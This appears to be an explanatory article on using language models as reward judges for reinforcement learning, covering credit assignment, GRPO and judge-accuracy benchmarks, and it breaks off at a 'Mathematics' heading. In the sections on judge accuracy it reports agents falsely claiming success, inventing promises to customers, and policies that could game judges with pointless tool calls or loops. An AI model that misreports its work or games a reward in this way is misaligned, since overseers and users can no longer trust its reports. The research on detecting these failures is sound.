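# Large language models as reward signals for reinforcement learning: accuracy, credit assignment over time, and hindsight bias

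## What does it mean to use a language model as a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The rules of chess determine the reward for a game, but there are no such rules for answering a research question or operating someone's phone. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that the reward formulas engineers write by hand for complex tasks are mostly poor or lead to unintended behaviour.

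Another source of reward is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a description of the task and a record of what happened, it can output a score. A language model in this role is usually called a judge. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 this way, and a later survey, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), lists it as the first study to design an agent's reward with a large language model.

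### A key, a door and a goal

Researchers who study delayed rewards often use a small puzzle in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with six actions: moving in each of four directions, picking something up, and using the key. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

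In a very small example, the first room is three squares wide and two deep. The key, the agent's starting square and the square in front of the door lie along the south wall, in that order from west to east. The goal is the first square beyond the doorway. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or after eight steps.

| Step | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | West, onto the key's square | West, onto the key's square |
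| 2 | Picks up the key | Picks up the key |
| 3 | East | North, away from the door |
| 4 | East, to the door | Applies the key where there is no door |
| 5 | Applies the key; the door opens | South, back to where the key lay |
| 6 | East, into the doorway | East |
| 7 | East, to the goal: reward 1 | East, to the door |
| 8 | | Applies the key; the door opens, time runs out: reward 0 |

Most of the failed attempt looks competent, but it ends two moves short. It failed because of the step north. The shortest route takes seven steps, which leaves one to spare, and a step in the wrong direction uses up two, one out and one back.

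The agent's decision rule is its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The state covers everything that matters for what follows, including the number of steps left. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training of language models counts them at full weight. In the puzzle, the return is therefore 1 or 0.

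Two averages build on this. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state *s* if the policy carries on as usual. Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action *a* and then carries on as usual. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose that, while the goal is still within reach, the policy takes the next useful action with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves one square the wrong way. The agent needs seven useful actions in a row to succeed, so the value at the start is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Once it has the key, it needs five more, and the value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The step north drops the value to zero, so the advantage of that step is about −0.59.

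Training uses advantages through the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's internal parameters θ so as to raise the expected return J:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to change θ to make the action just taken more likely. The advantage sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. The sum runs over all the actions in an attempt, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over many attempts. Any error in the reward affects the policy only through the advantage.

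The policy may be a small network that steers an agent through a maze, or it may itself be a language model. For a language model policy, Yang and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and each action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. For language models that browse the web or run software, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats everything the model writes in one turn as a single action, because the environment responds only between turns.

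### Why every token gets the same credit

The puzzle's reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives once, at the end, or not at all. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to that reward, and it gets harder as the sequence of actions gets longer. Zhang, surveying the field up to July 2026, puts the length at about 500 tokens for a school mathematics problem and 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. Tool-using agents often take 10 to 100 turns or more and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

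An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tackles the problem with a second network that estimates the value at every token, which gives each token an advantage of its own. That network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward, as the Chinese company DeepSeek argued in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek's replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does away with the second network. The policy makes G attempts at the same task, each attempt *i* receives a reward rᵢ, and token *t* of attempt *i* gets the advantage

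$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The token position *t* appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token in an attempt receives the same number.

If the two attempts at the puzzle form a group, their rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every step of the successful attempt gets +1 and every step of the failed one gets −1. Picking up the key therefore earns +1 in one attempt and −1 in the other. Over many attempts this evens out to a fair degree, because an attempt without the key always fails, so picking it up is more common among the successes, but the credit is noisy. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories but becomes less informative as they get longer, since a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions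 after it.

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing. For that reason, *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which trains an agent to operate phones, leaves out tasks that every model solves or every model fails.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) nonetheless used GRPO to train its reasoning model, and uniform credit remains common. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) describe it as the usual practice in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, which sets out to improve on it.

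When a judge supplies the reward, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between its scores. If a judge gives two nearly identical answers 0.70 and 0.72, the formula turns these scores into −1 and +1, the same values it would produce if one answer had failed and the other had succeeded. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on a judge's scores, subtracts an average but does not divide, so that small variations in the judge's scores do not cause large updates.

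### Four ways to get a reward out of a language model

The most direct way to use a language model as a reward signal is to have it score the whole trajectory once it is over. In Kwon and colleagues' set-up, the user writes the prompt once, before training starts. After each attempt, the language model receives the task, the user's objective and the outcome as text, and is asked whether the outcome meets the objective. Its answer becomes the reward. Later systems differ in how much information they give the judge. In *Long-MDR*, the judge compares the final answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) also receives the tool results, so that a plausible answer with no evidence behind it cannot earn full reward. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives the judge the goal, all outputs and actions, and the screen at every step.

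This requires a call to the language model for every attempt, and training takes many attempts. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, advises against calling a hosted judge inside GRPO because it adds a long delay for a small gain in signal. For users who still want to call one, the toolkit can put all the attempts into a single prompt and require a strict ranking, which suits GRPO because it only compares attempts with each other.

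A judge can also score each step. Pignatelli and colleagues show the model one transition at a time, meaning the situation before and after an action. The model first breaks the task into subgoals, or takes a list of them from a human, and then judges whether the transition achieved each one. Each yes adds a bonus to the task's own reward. The phone agent's judge instead reads the entire trajectory and then rates every action +1 if the step was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. Its input includes the outcome even when it rates the first action, which can introduce hindsight and outcome bias. A process reward model (PRM), a network trained specifically to score steps, usually receives only the task and the steps so far.

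Step scores need a training rule that can use them, and *DeepSeekMath* includes one. The rule normalizes the step scores across the group of answers sampled for the same question, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end.

The third form asks only for comparisons. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, draw pairs of observations at random from within recorded trajectories and ask a language model which of the two shows more progress towards the goal. The answers become training data for a separate, smaller reward model *r*, fitted so that

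$$P(o_1 \text{ preferred to } o_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(o_1)-r(o_2))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most training on human preferences. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The language model usually makes its comparisons before the policy starts to learn, and the reward model then scores every observation without the language model. But when Klissarov and colleagues wanted the rewards to encourage exploration in the dungeon game NetHack, comparisons collected in advance made performance collapse, and they had to keep querying the language model during training.

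In the fourth form, the language model writes a program that computes the reward. Cao and colleagues describe Eureka, a system that gives the model the environment's source code and a task description, then samples several candidate reward functions. Each candidate is used to train a policy. The model revises the code using the best result, and the cycle repeats. During each training run, the code computes the reward without the language model. People can read the code, which they cannot do with a network's scores, but the code needs quantities such as "key in inventory" to compute the reward. Klissarov and colleagues found that this form depended heavily on whether the environment supplied these quantities.

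| Form | What the language model sees | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a trajectory | The task and the final result, or the whole record | After every attempt |
| Scoring steps | One transition, the steps so far, or the whole record | For every step, during the attempt or after it |
| Comparing pairs | Two observations or short sequences | Usually before training; then the reward model takes over |
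| Writing reward code | Task description and environment code | Before training and between runs |

Some researchers measure how closely the model's internal representation of an observation matches that of a written goal, instead of using the model's text output. This was the weakest method in Klissarov and colleagues' comparison.

Each form would give the following rewards in the puzzle if the language model made no mistakes. The reward model's scores (0 without the key, 1 with it, 2 with the door open, 3 at the goal) and the reward code are invented for illustration. The code gives 0.1 the first time the agent holds the key, 0.1 the first time the door is open, and 1 at the goal.

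| Reward | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Environment alone | 1 at step 7 | 0 |
| Trajectory judge, yes or no | 1 | 0 |
| Trajectory judge, progress and quality | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Step judge, subgoals "key" and "door" | 1 at steps 2 and 5 | 1 at steps 2 and 8 |
| Step judge, necessary / useless / off course | +1 at every step | +1, +1, −1, 0, +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Reward model from pairs | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
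| Reward code | 0.1 at steps 2 and 5, 1 at step 7 | 0.1 at steps 2 and 8 |

The progress-and-quality row uses the formula from *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*. The formula gives half its weight to the share of necessary subgoals that the agent reached, here three out of three or two out of three. The other half goes to the number of necessary subgoals divided by the number of steps taken, which is meant to discourage detours. As published, this second term does not depend on success, so an agent that gave up after one step would receive 1.5, more than twice the reward for solving the puzzle, unless something outside the formula caps the ratio.

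The invented reward model can also be exploited. It gives the successful attempt a total of 10, but an agent that opened the door at step 5 and then stayed in front of it until time ran out would get 11. In earlier work on NetHack, Klissarov and other colleagues countered repetition by dividing each reward by the cube of the number of times the observation had occurred in the episode. A more general remedy comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one. A theorem gives the conditions under which these additions leave the best policy unchanged.

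### What a step score might measure

The two step judges in the table score the failed attempt differently, though neither has made an error, because they measure different things. One rewards the opened door at step 8 and assigns nothing to the step north, while the other marks the step north as harmful. A step judge can measure at least three different things.

A score can measure validity, meaning whether a step is sound on its own. Many process reward models for mathematics learn from labels that mark each line of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that such labels do not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. For example, a line of algebra can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

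A score can measure progress, meaning whether a step brings the situation closer to the goal. Pignatelli and colleagues' subgoals measure this coarsely. In the puzzle, progress can be measured more finely by how much each step reduces the number of steps still needed.

It can instead measure advantage, which depends on the agent's policy. If the policy is to always pick up the key when the agent is standing on it, picking it up has an advantage of exactly zero, however essential the key is, because the action is no better than the policy's average.

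The measures differ in the failed attempt. The advantages below are for the policy that takes the useful action nine times out of ten, and the last column repeats the uniform credit from the group of two.

| Step of the failed attempt | Valid? | Progress | Advantage | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. West, onto the key's square | Yes | +1 | +0.05 | −1 |
| 2. Picks up the key | Yes | +1 | +0.06 | −1 |
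| 3. North | Yes | −1 | −0.59 | −1 |
| 4. Applies the key where there is no door | No | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5. South | Yes | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6. East | Yes | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7. East, to the door | Yes | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8. Opens the door | Yes | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A judge of validity would object only to step 4, which did no harm because the attempt could no longer succeed. Steps 5 to 8 make as much progress as any in the successful attempt. Advantage assigns nearly all the blame to the step north. It is the quantity the policy gradient requires, but it is also the hardest to judge from the text alone, because the judge would have to know how many steps were left and how this particular policy tends to behave.

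The terms used in the literature do not distinguish these. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that step rewards should measure "progress", which it defines as advantage under a separate "prover" policy rather than the policy being trained. It uses advantage instead of using Q directly, partly because a high Q may reflect a good position that earlier steps had already secured, as can happen in the puzzle. The advantage also depends on the prover. Picking up the key has an advantage of 0.06 under the policy that acts usefully nine times in ten, less than 0.02 under one that does so half the time, and about 0.01 under one that hardly ever errs.

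Scoring models with the same name can measure different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers can also label steps for a process reward model by letting a policy continue from an intermediate point and recording how the continuations end. A model trained on those labels estimates the chance of success from that point, which is a value, while one trained on a mathematician's line-by-line marks estimates correctness. Both are called process reward models. It is even less clear what a prompted judge measures, since a request to rate each step's "contribution" could produce an estimate of value, correctness or causal credit. Zhang argues that the scores of judges and process reward models are only proxies for causal credit until someone calibrates them against what happens when the policy continues from that point, or when a different action replaces the step.

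## How well can a language model judge a whole trajectory?

A verdict on a whole trajectory is easier to check than a step score, because a person or a program can often determine whether the agent did the task. Researchers have compared judges' verdicts with expert labels, the final state of the environment, and faults they planted themselves.

### Web tasks with expert labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of agents operating websites. A team of six experts labeled each one a success or a failure. Two experts labeled each trajectory in a subset, and they agreed 89.3% of the time.

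The main measure for the 12 judges in the study was precision, the share of trajectories a judge called successful that the experts also called successful. Precision matters for training because every failed trajectory that a judge accepts earns a reward. The most precise judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall, the share of true successes it recognized, of 83.1%. The hand-written rules that come with the tasks had a higher precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. For example, one rule accepted the answer "Acadia National Park" but rejected a full sentence containing those words.

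The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. Precision alone does not give this rate, because precision also depends on how many attempts succeed. For WebArena, one of the five task sets, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o accepted 45 of 191 failed attempts, or about 24%.

The judge made many of these errors because it accepted the agent's own account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another put a box of cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge reported a purchase. Extra input did not reliably help. The smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% with neither a screenshot of the final page nor its text outline, 64.5% with the screenshot, and 62.1% with both.

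The expert labels may be too generous. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, rechecked 30 of the trajectories labeled successful and disputed the label on 8. If they are right, some verdicts counted as correct were false positives, and the judges' precision was even lower.

### Choosing the better of two trajectories

GRPO only compares attempts with each other, so a judge whose absolute scores are unreliable might still be useful if it can tell which attempt was better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,171 pairs of trajectories from agents that call software tools. Both agents in a pair have the same task and tools. The pairs cover planning (484), recovery from tool errors (361), requests for which no available tool helps (275) and requests that the agent should refuse (51).

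About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary agent runs. The rest contain deliberate errors, some of them made by changing only the agent's visible text in a good run, so that length and style give nothing away. A panel of language models chose the better trajectory in each pair, which means that the reference labels come from the same kind of system as the evaluators under test. As a check, two people compared 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

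$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The best evaluator of each type did better, but not by much:

| Type of evaluator | How it compares trajectories | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
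| Scalar reward model | Gives each trajectory a number separately | 69.21% |
| Generative reward model | Reads both, writes a critique and chooses; specially trained | 66.45% |
| General language model as judge | Reads both, writes a critique and chooses; only prompted | 69.96% |

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 chose correctly in 84.8% of the refusal pairs but in only 45.8% of the hard planning pairs with several user turns, which is worse than guessing. Scalar reward models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals. But on recovery from errors, the best of them matched the best general judge at about 75%, perhaps because error messages are an explicit signal.

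When no tool was useful, judges often preferred an agent that called one anyway over an agent that simply answered. A policy trained on such a judge could raise its score with pointless tool calls. Judges also tended to count any retry as a recovery, even when the agent repeated the same call that had just failed. If the user changed the request midway, weaker judges still rewarded agents for completing the original plan.

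A judge with 70% accuracy can still improve results when it only has to pick among finished attempts. On a separate benchmark of tool use, Wang, Hu and colleagues sampled four attempts per task and let each evaluator choose one. Random choice scored 49.3, the best general judge scored 55.1, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5, so the judge captured about half of the possible gain. A judge with near-chance accuracy on the pairs scored 49.4, about the same as random choice.

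### Longer trajectories

Accuracy on these pairs was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The general judges' accuracy fell most steeply, probably because they must read two trajectories at once. The evidence for this drop is thin because very few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens. The longest single trajectory in the benchmark has just under 30,000, and most are far shorter. When the pairs are grouped by number of turns instead, general judges did better on the longest trajectories, with 65.8% accuracy on those with more than 30 turns and 60.2% on those with five or fewer. Scalar reward models were right only 52.0% of the time on the longest group.

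Newer models can handle much longer inputs. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol entire records of agents operating a computer, averaging about 145,000 tokens per task, and asked it which subgoals the agent had completed. It judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer working independently. It was much weaker at recognizing when a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu option did not exist. On a measure that weights possible and impossible cases equally, it scored 61.9 and the human 91.6. Human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as impossible and the model only 5.1%, so a reward based on its verdicts could penalize an agent for failing at an impossible subgoal.

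Length remains a greater problem when the judge has to find the error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at identifying the first wrong step fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of trajectories. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures to their source, outperformed competing methods but found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

### Flagging a fault without detecting it

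Accuracy figures like these reflect both how well a judge responds to errors and how readily it finds fault in general. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separates the two with a simulated customer-support desk that handles refund requests. Under the written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and finally reply to the customer without claiming anything the records do not support. As in a real payment system, nothing prevents the agent from issuing a refund without checking eligibility.

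A fixed script produces the clean runs by following the procedure perfectly. Another program creates each faulty run by changing one step of a clean run and replaying it, so the type and location of every fault are known. The test set has 400 runs, with 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six types of fault.

Two judges use the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The outcome judge receives only the customer's request and the final reply. The step judge also receives every step, with instructions to check each one against the procedure. Recall here is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags.

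| Fault | Changes the reply? | Outcome judge: recall | Paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
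| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The first four faults don't change the reply, so the outcome judge receives the same text for the faulty and clean runs. It cannot detect these faults, yet its recall is between 34% and 76%.

Paired discrimination explains the discrepancy. It is the rate at which a judge flags faulty runs minus the rate at which it flags their clean originals. With τᵢ for a faulty run, τᵢ⁰ for its original, and J equal to 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it does not,

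$$\Delta_J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

For example, the outcome judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund. If all 17 runs had skipped the eligibility check but ended with the same replies, the judge would have flagged the same 13. Its recall would be 13/17, or 76%, but this would only be the rate at which it flags this kind of reply, and its paired discrimination would be 13/17 − 13/17 = 0.

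Even when the faults are sorted by severity, recall overstates how well the outcome judge detects them. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing resolution, and 45% of those that left the outcome correct. Paired discrimination was only +0.39 and +0.05 respectively, and came entirely from the two fault types that change the reply. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the other four types dropped to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

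The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. A sample of 100 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's alarms would be false.

The judge did poorly on invented promises, even though its input included both the reply and everything the agent had done. It caught all 8 replies that offered a voucher as an apology, but only 1 of the 42 that contained one of the other three inventions. One reply claimed that the agent had also canceled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps and rated the run correct with a confidence of 0.92. A majority vote over three samples did not help, because on most of these runs all three samples missed the promise.

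A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received the same instructions as the step judge and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about −0.01. In 222 of its 297 correct flags, it also named the right step. Its answers evidently contained some information about where the fault was, but its yes-or-no verdict would be useless as a reward.

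The two 14B judges differed in both their instructions and their input, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. When the model was told to check every step but given only the reply, it could not separate the first four types of fault from their originals. When it was given all the steps but told to judge only the reply, it reached +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was given all the steps and told to check them.

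The judge scored perfectly on planted faults but did worse on an agent's own mistakes. The 14B model itself acted as the support agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 of them faulty, all because the agent stopped too early. With the step-checking instructions, the judge flagged 6 of those 13 runs and 4 of the other 47. A judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 but also 18 of the 47. The checker cannot recognize every type of fault, so some of the flags on the 47 runs may have been correct.

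### What a judge must be shown

A judge needs to see the agent's actions whenever the reward is supposed to depend on them. If two attempts at the same refund end with the same reply, but only one included an eligibility check, a judge that reads only the reply has no basis for scoring them differently, however capable it is. GRPO will then not systematically favor the attempt that included the check.

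A judge also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier, a judge for computer-use agents, to meet this need. A language model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it cannot tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones, instead of reading all of them at once or only the last few. The system scores the attempt from the agent's text, then again with the screenshots, which override the text wherever the two conflict. In one case, the agent reported that a research paper found a 6.2% improvement, but the screenshot showed 2.8%.

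The Universal Verifier gives each trajectory two scores. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score, which also covers the whole trajectory, is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out the task well. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A single score would have to either penalize the agent for the login wall or reward a failed attempt.

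Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 trajectories labeled in-house and 106 labeled by outside annotators. The table gives the results for the outcome score, first on the in-house set and then on the outside set.

| Judge | Language model | Kappa with humans | Failed attempts accepted | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
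| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design rather than to its newer language model. The in-house results only partly support this, since just switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut its false positives from 45% to 10%, although it then missed more successes. The designer had also refined the verifier on those same 140 trajectories. The outside data are stronger evidence because, with the same language model, the older judges accepted more than a quarter of the failed attempts, while the Universal Verifier accepted 8%.

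The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only after the people have read the verifier's reasoning. Before the outside annotators saw that reasoning, their individual verdicts agreed with the verifier's at a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. After they read it, agreement with the verifier rose to 0.63. Of the 34 outcome verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure. The annotators may have recognized errors they had overlooked, and some of them described doing so, but the higher figure no longer measures independent agreement.

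Screenshots don't show some of the evidence a judge needs, such as the contents of a saved file or a setting on a page the agent never opened. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the probe, to collect such evidence before the judge gives its verdict. The judge first lists the conditions for success and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The probe then checks the live system for evidence on the unresolved conditions, with instructions not to change anything. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, for instance, finding one slide without notes is enough to show that the task failed.

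The judge learns through reinforcement learning when to use a probe. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1.0 without a probe and 0.7 with one, while a wrong verdict earns −0.7 without a probe and −0.3 with one. Leaving the case undecided earns −1.0. Under these rewards, if a probe were certain to reveal the truth, the judge should skip it only when it is already more than about 82% sure.

On desktop tasks, the trained judge's agreement with programs that check the true final state rose from 74.09% without probing to 82.00% with up to two rounds of probing. This judge has only 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, prompted to use the same probe without special training, reached 81.88% but used more than twice as many tokens for probing. Averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks, agreement was 74.08% for the trained judge and 68.13% for GPT-5.4. On web tasks alone, the trained judge's agreement was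 only 62.75%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but their other figures give a minimum number of false positives. While the trained judge was rewarding an agent in training, it disagreed with the checking programs in 18.6% of cases. Missed successes can explain at most 4.6 percentage points of this and undecided cases another 0.4, so the judge must have rewarded a failure in at least 13 of every 100 attempts.

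## How well can a language model score single steps?

A single score for a whole trajectory, even a perfectly accurate one, gives every step the same credit. To tell the steps apart, a judge has to score each one, and those scores are harder to check. For example, a program can confirm that an order went through, but not that a particular click helped.

### An early test in the key-and-door room

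In 2024, Pignatelli and colleagues tried this in the room with the key and the door, using a method called CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models). A randomly moving agent produced 256 single transitions. It picked up the key or unlocked the door in 171 of them and did neither in the other 85. A human annotator provided the reference labels by answering the same prompts as the models. The models received either the full game screen, 21 rows of 79 characters, or only the nine-by-nine area around the agent. Some prompts supplied the two subgoals, and others told the model to propose its own.

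| Subgoals | View | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Achievements recognized | Other transitions rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Full screen | Gemma 1.1 7B | 70% | 61% | 12% |
| Supplied | Cropped | Mixtral 8x7B | 70% | 77% | 44% |
| Self-invented | Full screen | Llama 3 70B | 72% | 96% | 78% |
| Self-invented | Cropped | Llama 3 70B | 75% | 93% | 61% |

Two thirds of the transitions reached a subgoal, so answering yes every time would have scored 67%, which makes these accuracies less impressive than they look. Llama 3 answered yes almost every time when it generated its own subgoals. Some of the errors arose because the models often listed subgoals, such as walking to an object, that the human reference did not include. When Llama 3 was given the two subgoals and the full screen, it rewarded only 3 of the 85 transitions that reached no subgoal, but it missed half of those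 that did.

False positives would matter more in training, because an untrained agent rarely reaches a subgoal. If 1 transition in 100 reached one, then at the rates in the first row, Gemma would reward about 6 of these in every 1,000 transitions, along with 116 transitions that reached no subgoal. Pignatelli and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so they did not test how such rewards would affect a policy.

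### Agents that use tools

The 1,000 trajectories in *AgentProcessBench* are longer and messier. Five language models each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks involved answering questions that need several lookups, researching on the web, calling software functions and serving customers. Two experts independently labeled all 8,509 steps, then settled disagreements by discussion.

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly moves the task forward. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

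The benchmark also has an error-propagation rule: every step that depends on a mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. In the failed attempt at the puzzle, the step north and applying the key where there is no door would both get −1. The step south would probably get +1 because it undoes the detour, even though the attempt could no longer succeed. The labels are therefore closer to measuring validity and progress than advantage.

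The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could see labels from three language models while labeling, which might have influenced them. However, their final labels matched those models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, and a separate group that relabeled 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels gave 84.1% of the steps the same label.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with its reasoning mode on, did best of the 20 models tested as judges. It labeled 81.6% of steps correctly, a few points below the second group of annotators. But it found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The best of the eleven Qwen and Llama models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 68.5% on labeling steps and 52.0% on finding the first error.

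The published proportions imply that about 63% of all steps are +1, so a judge that gave every step +1 would be right that often. Eight of the eleven Qwen and Llama models did worse than this baseline.

The first error is harder to find partly because of the propagation rule, under which one early mistake can turn a long run of later steps into −1. A judge can therefore detect that the attempt has gone wrong, label most steps correctly and still miss the first error. The label on that step matters most for credit assignment, but finding the error does not establish that it caused the failure.

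Both judges, Gemini and the Qwen model, also gave +1 too often to steps of every kind, and Qwen did so more. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they frequently labeled +1. Often nobody can tell from a search alone whether it was useful, because that depends on whether the agent later uses what it found. *GPRM* (2026) therefore has the scorer read the later steps too, so the policy must continue from a candidate step to the end of the episode before that step can be scored.

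Across the 20 models, accuracy on steps and accuracy on final outcomes had a correlation of 0.81, so a model that judges outcomes well is likely to judge steps well. However, some Llama and Qwen models with about the same outcome accuracy, around 57%, differed markedly in step accuracy.

Step labels can still help a judge choose among attempts it considers successful. In one experiment, a judge picked one of eight attempts at each web research task. Taking the first attempt that DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking considered successful solved 56.6% of the tasks, and using its step labels to choose among the attempts it had accepted raised this to 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks for DeepSeek and one for Gemini. When the DeepSeek judge scored each step independently, without the propagation rule, the share of tasks solved dropped to 50.9%.

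Language model judges may agree much more closely with people when given specific criteria. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents' turns on four dimensions, using rubrics written for each task. Its ratings correlated at 0.912 with the average ratings of human experts who used the same rubrics, although the test covered only 50 turns.

### Mathematics

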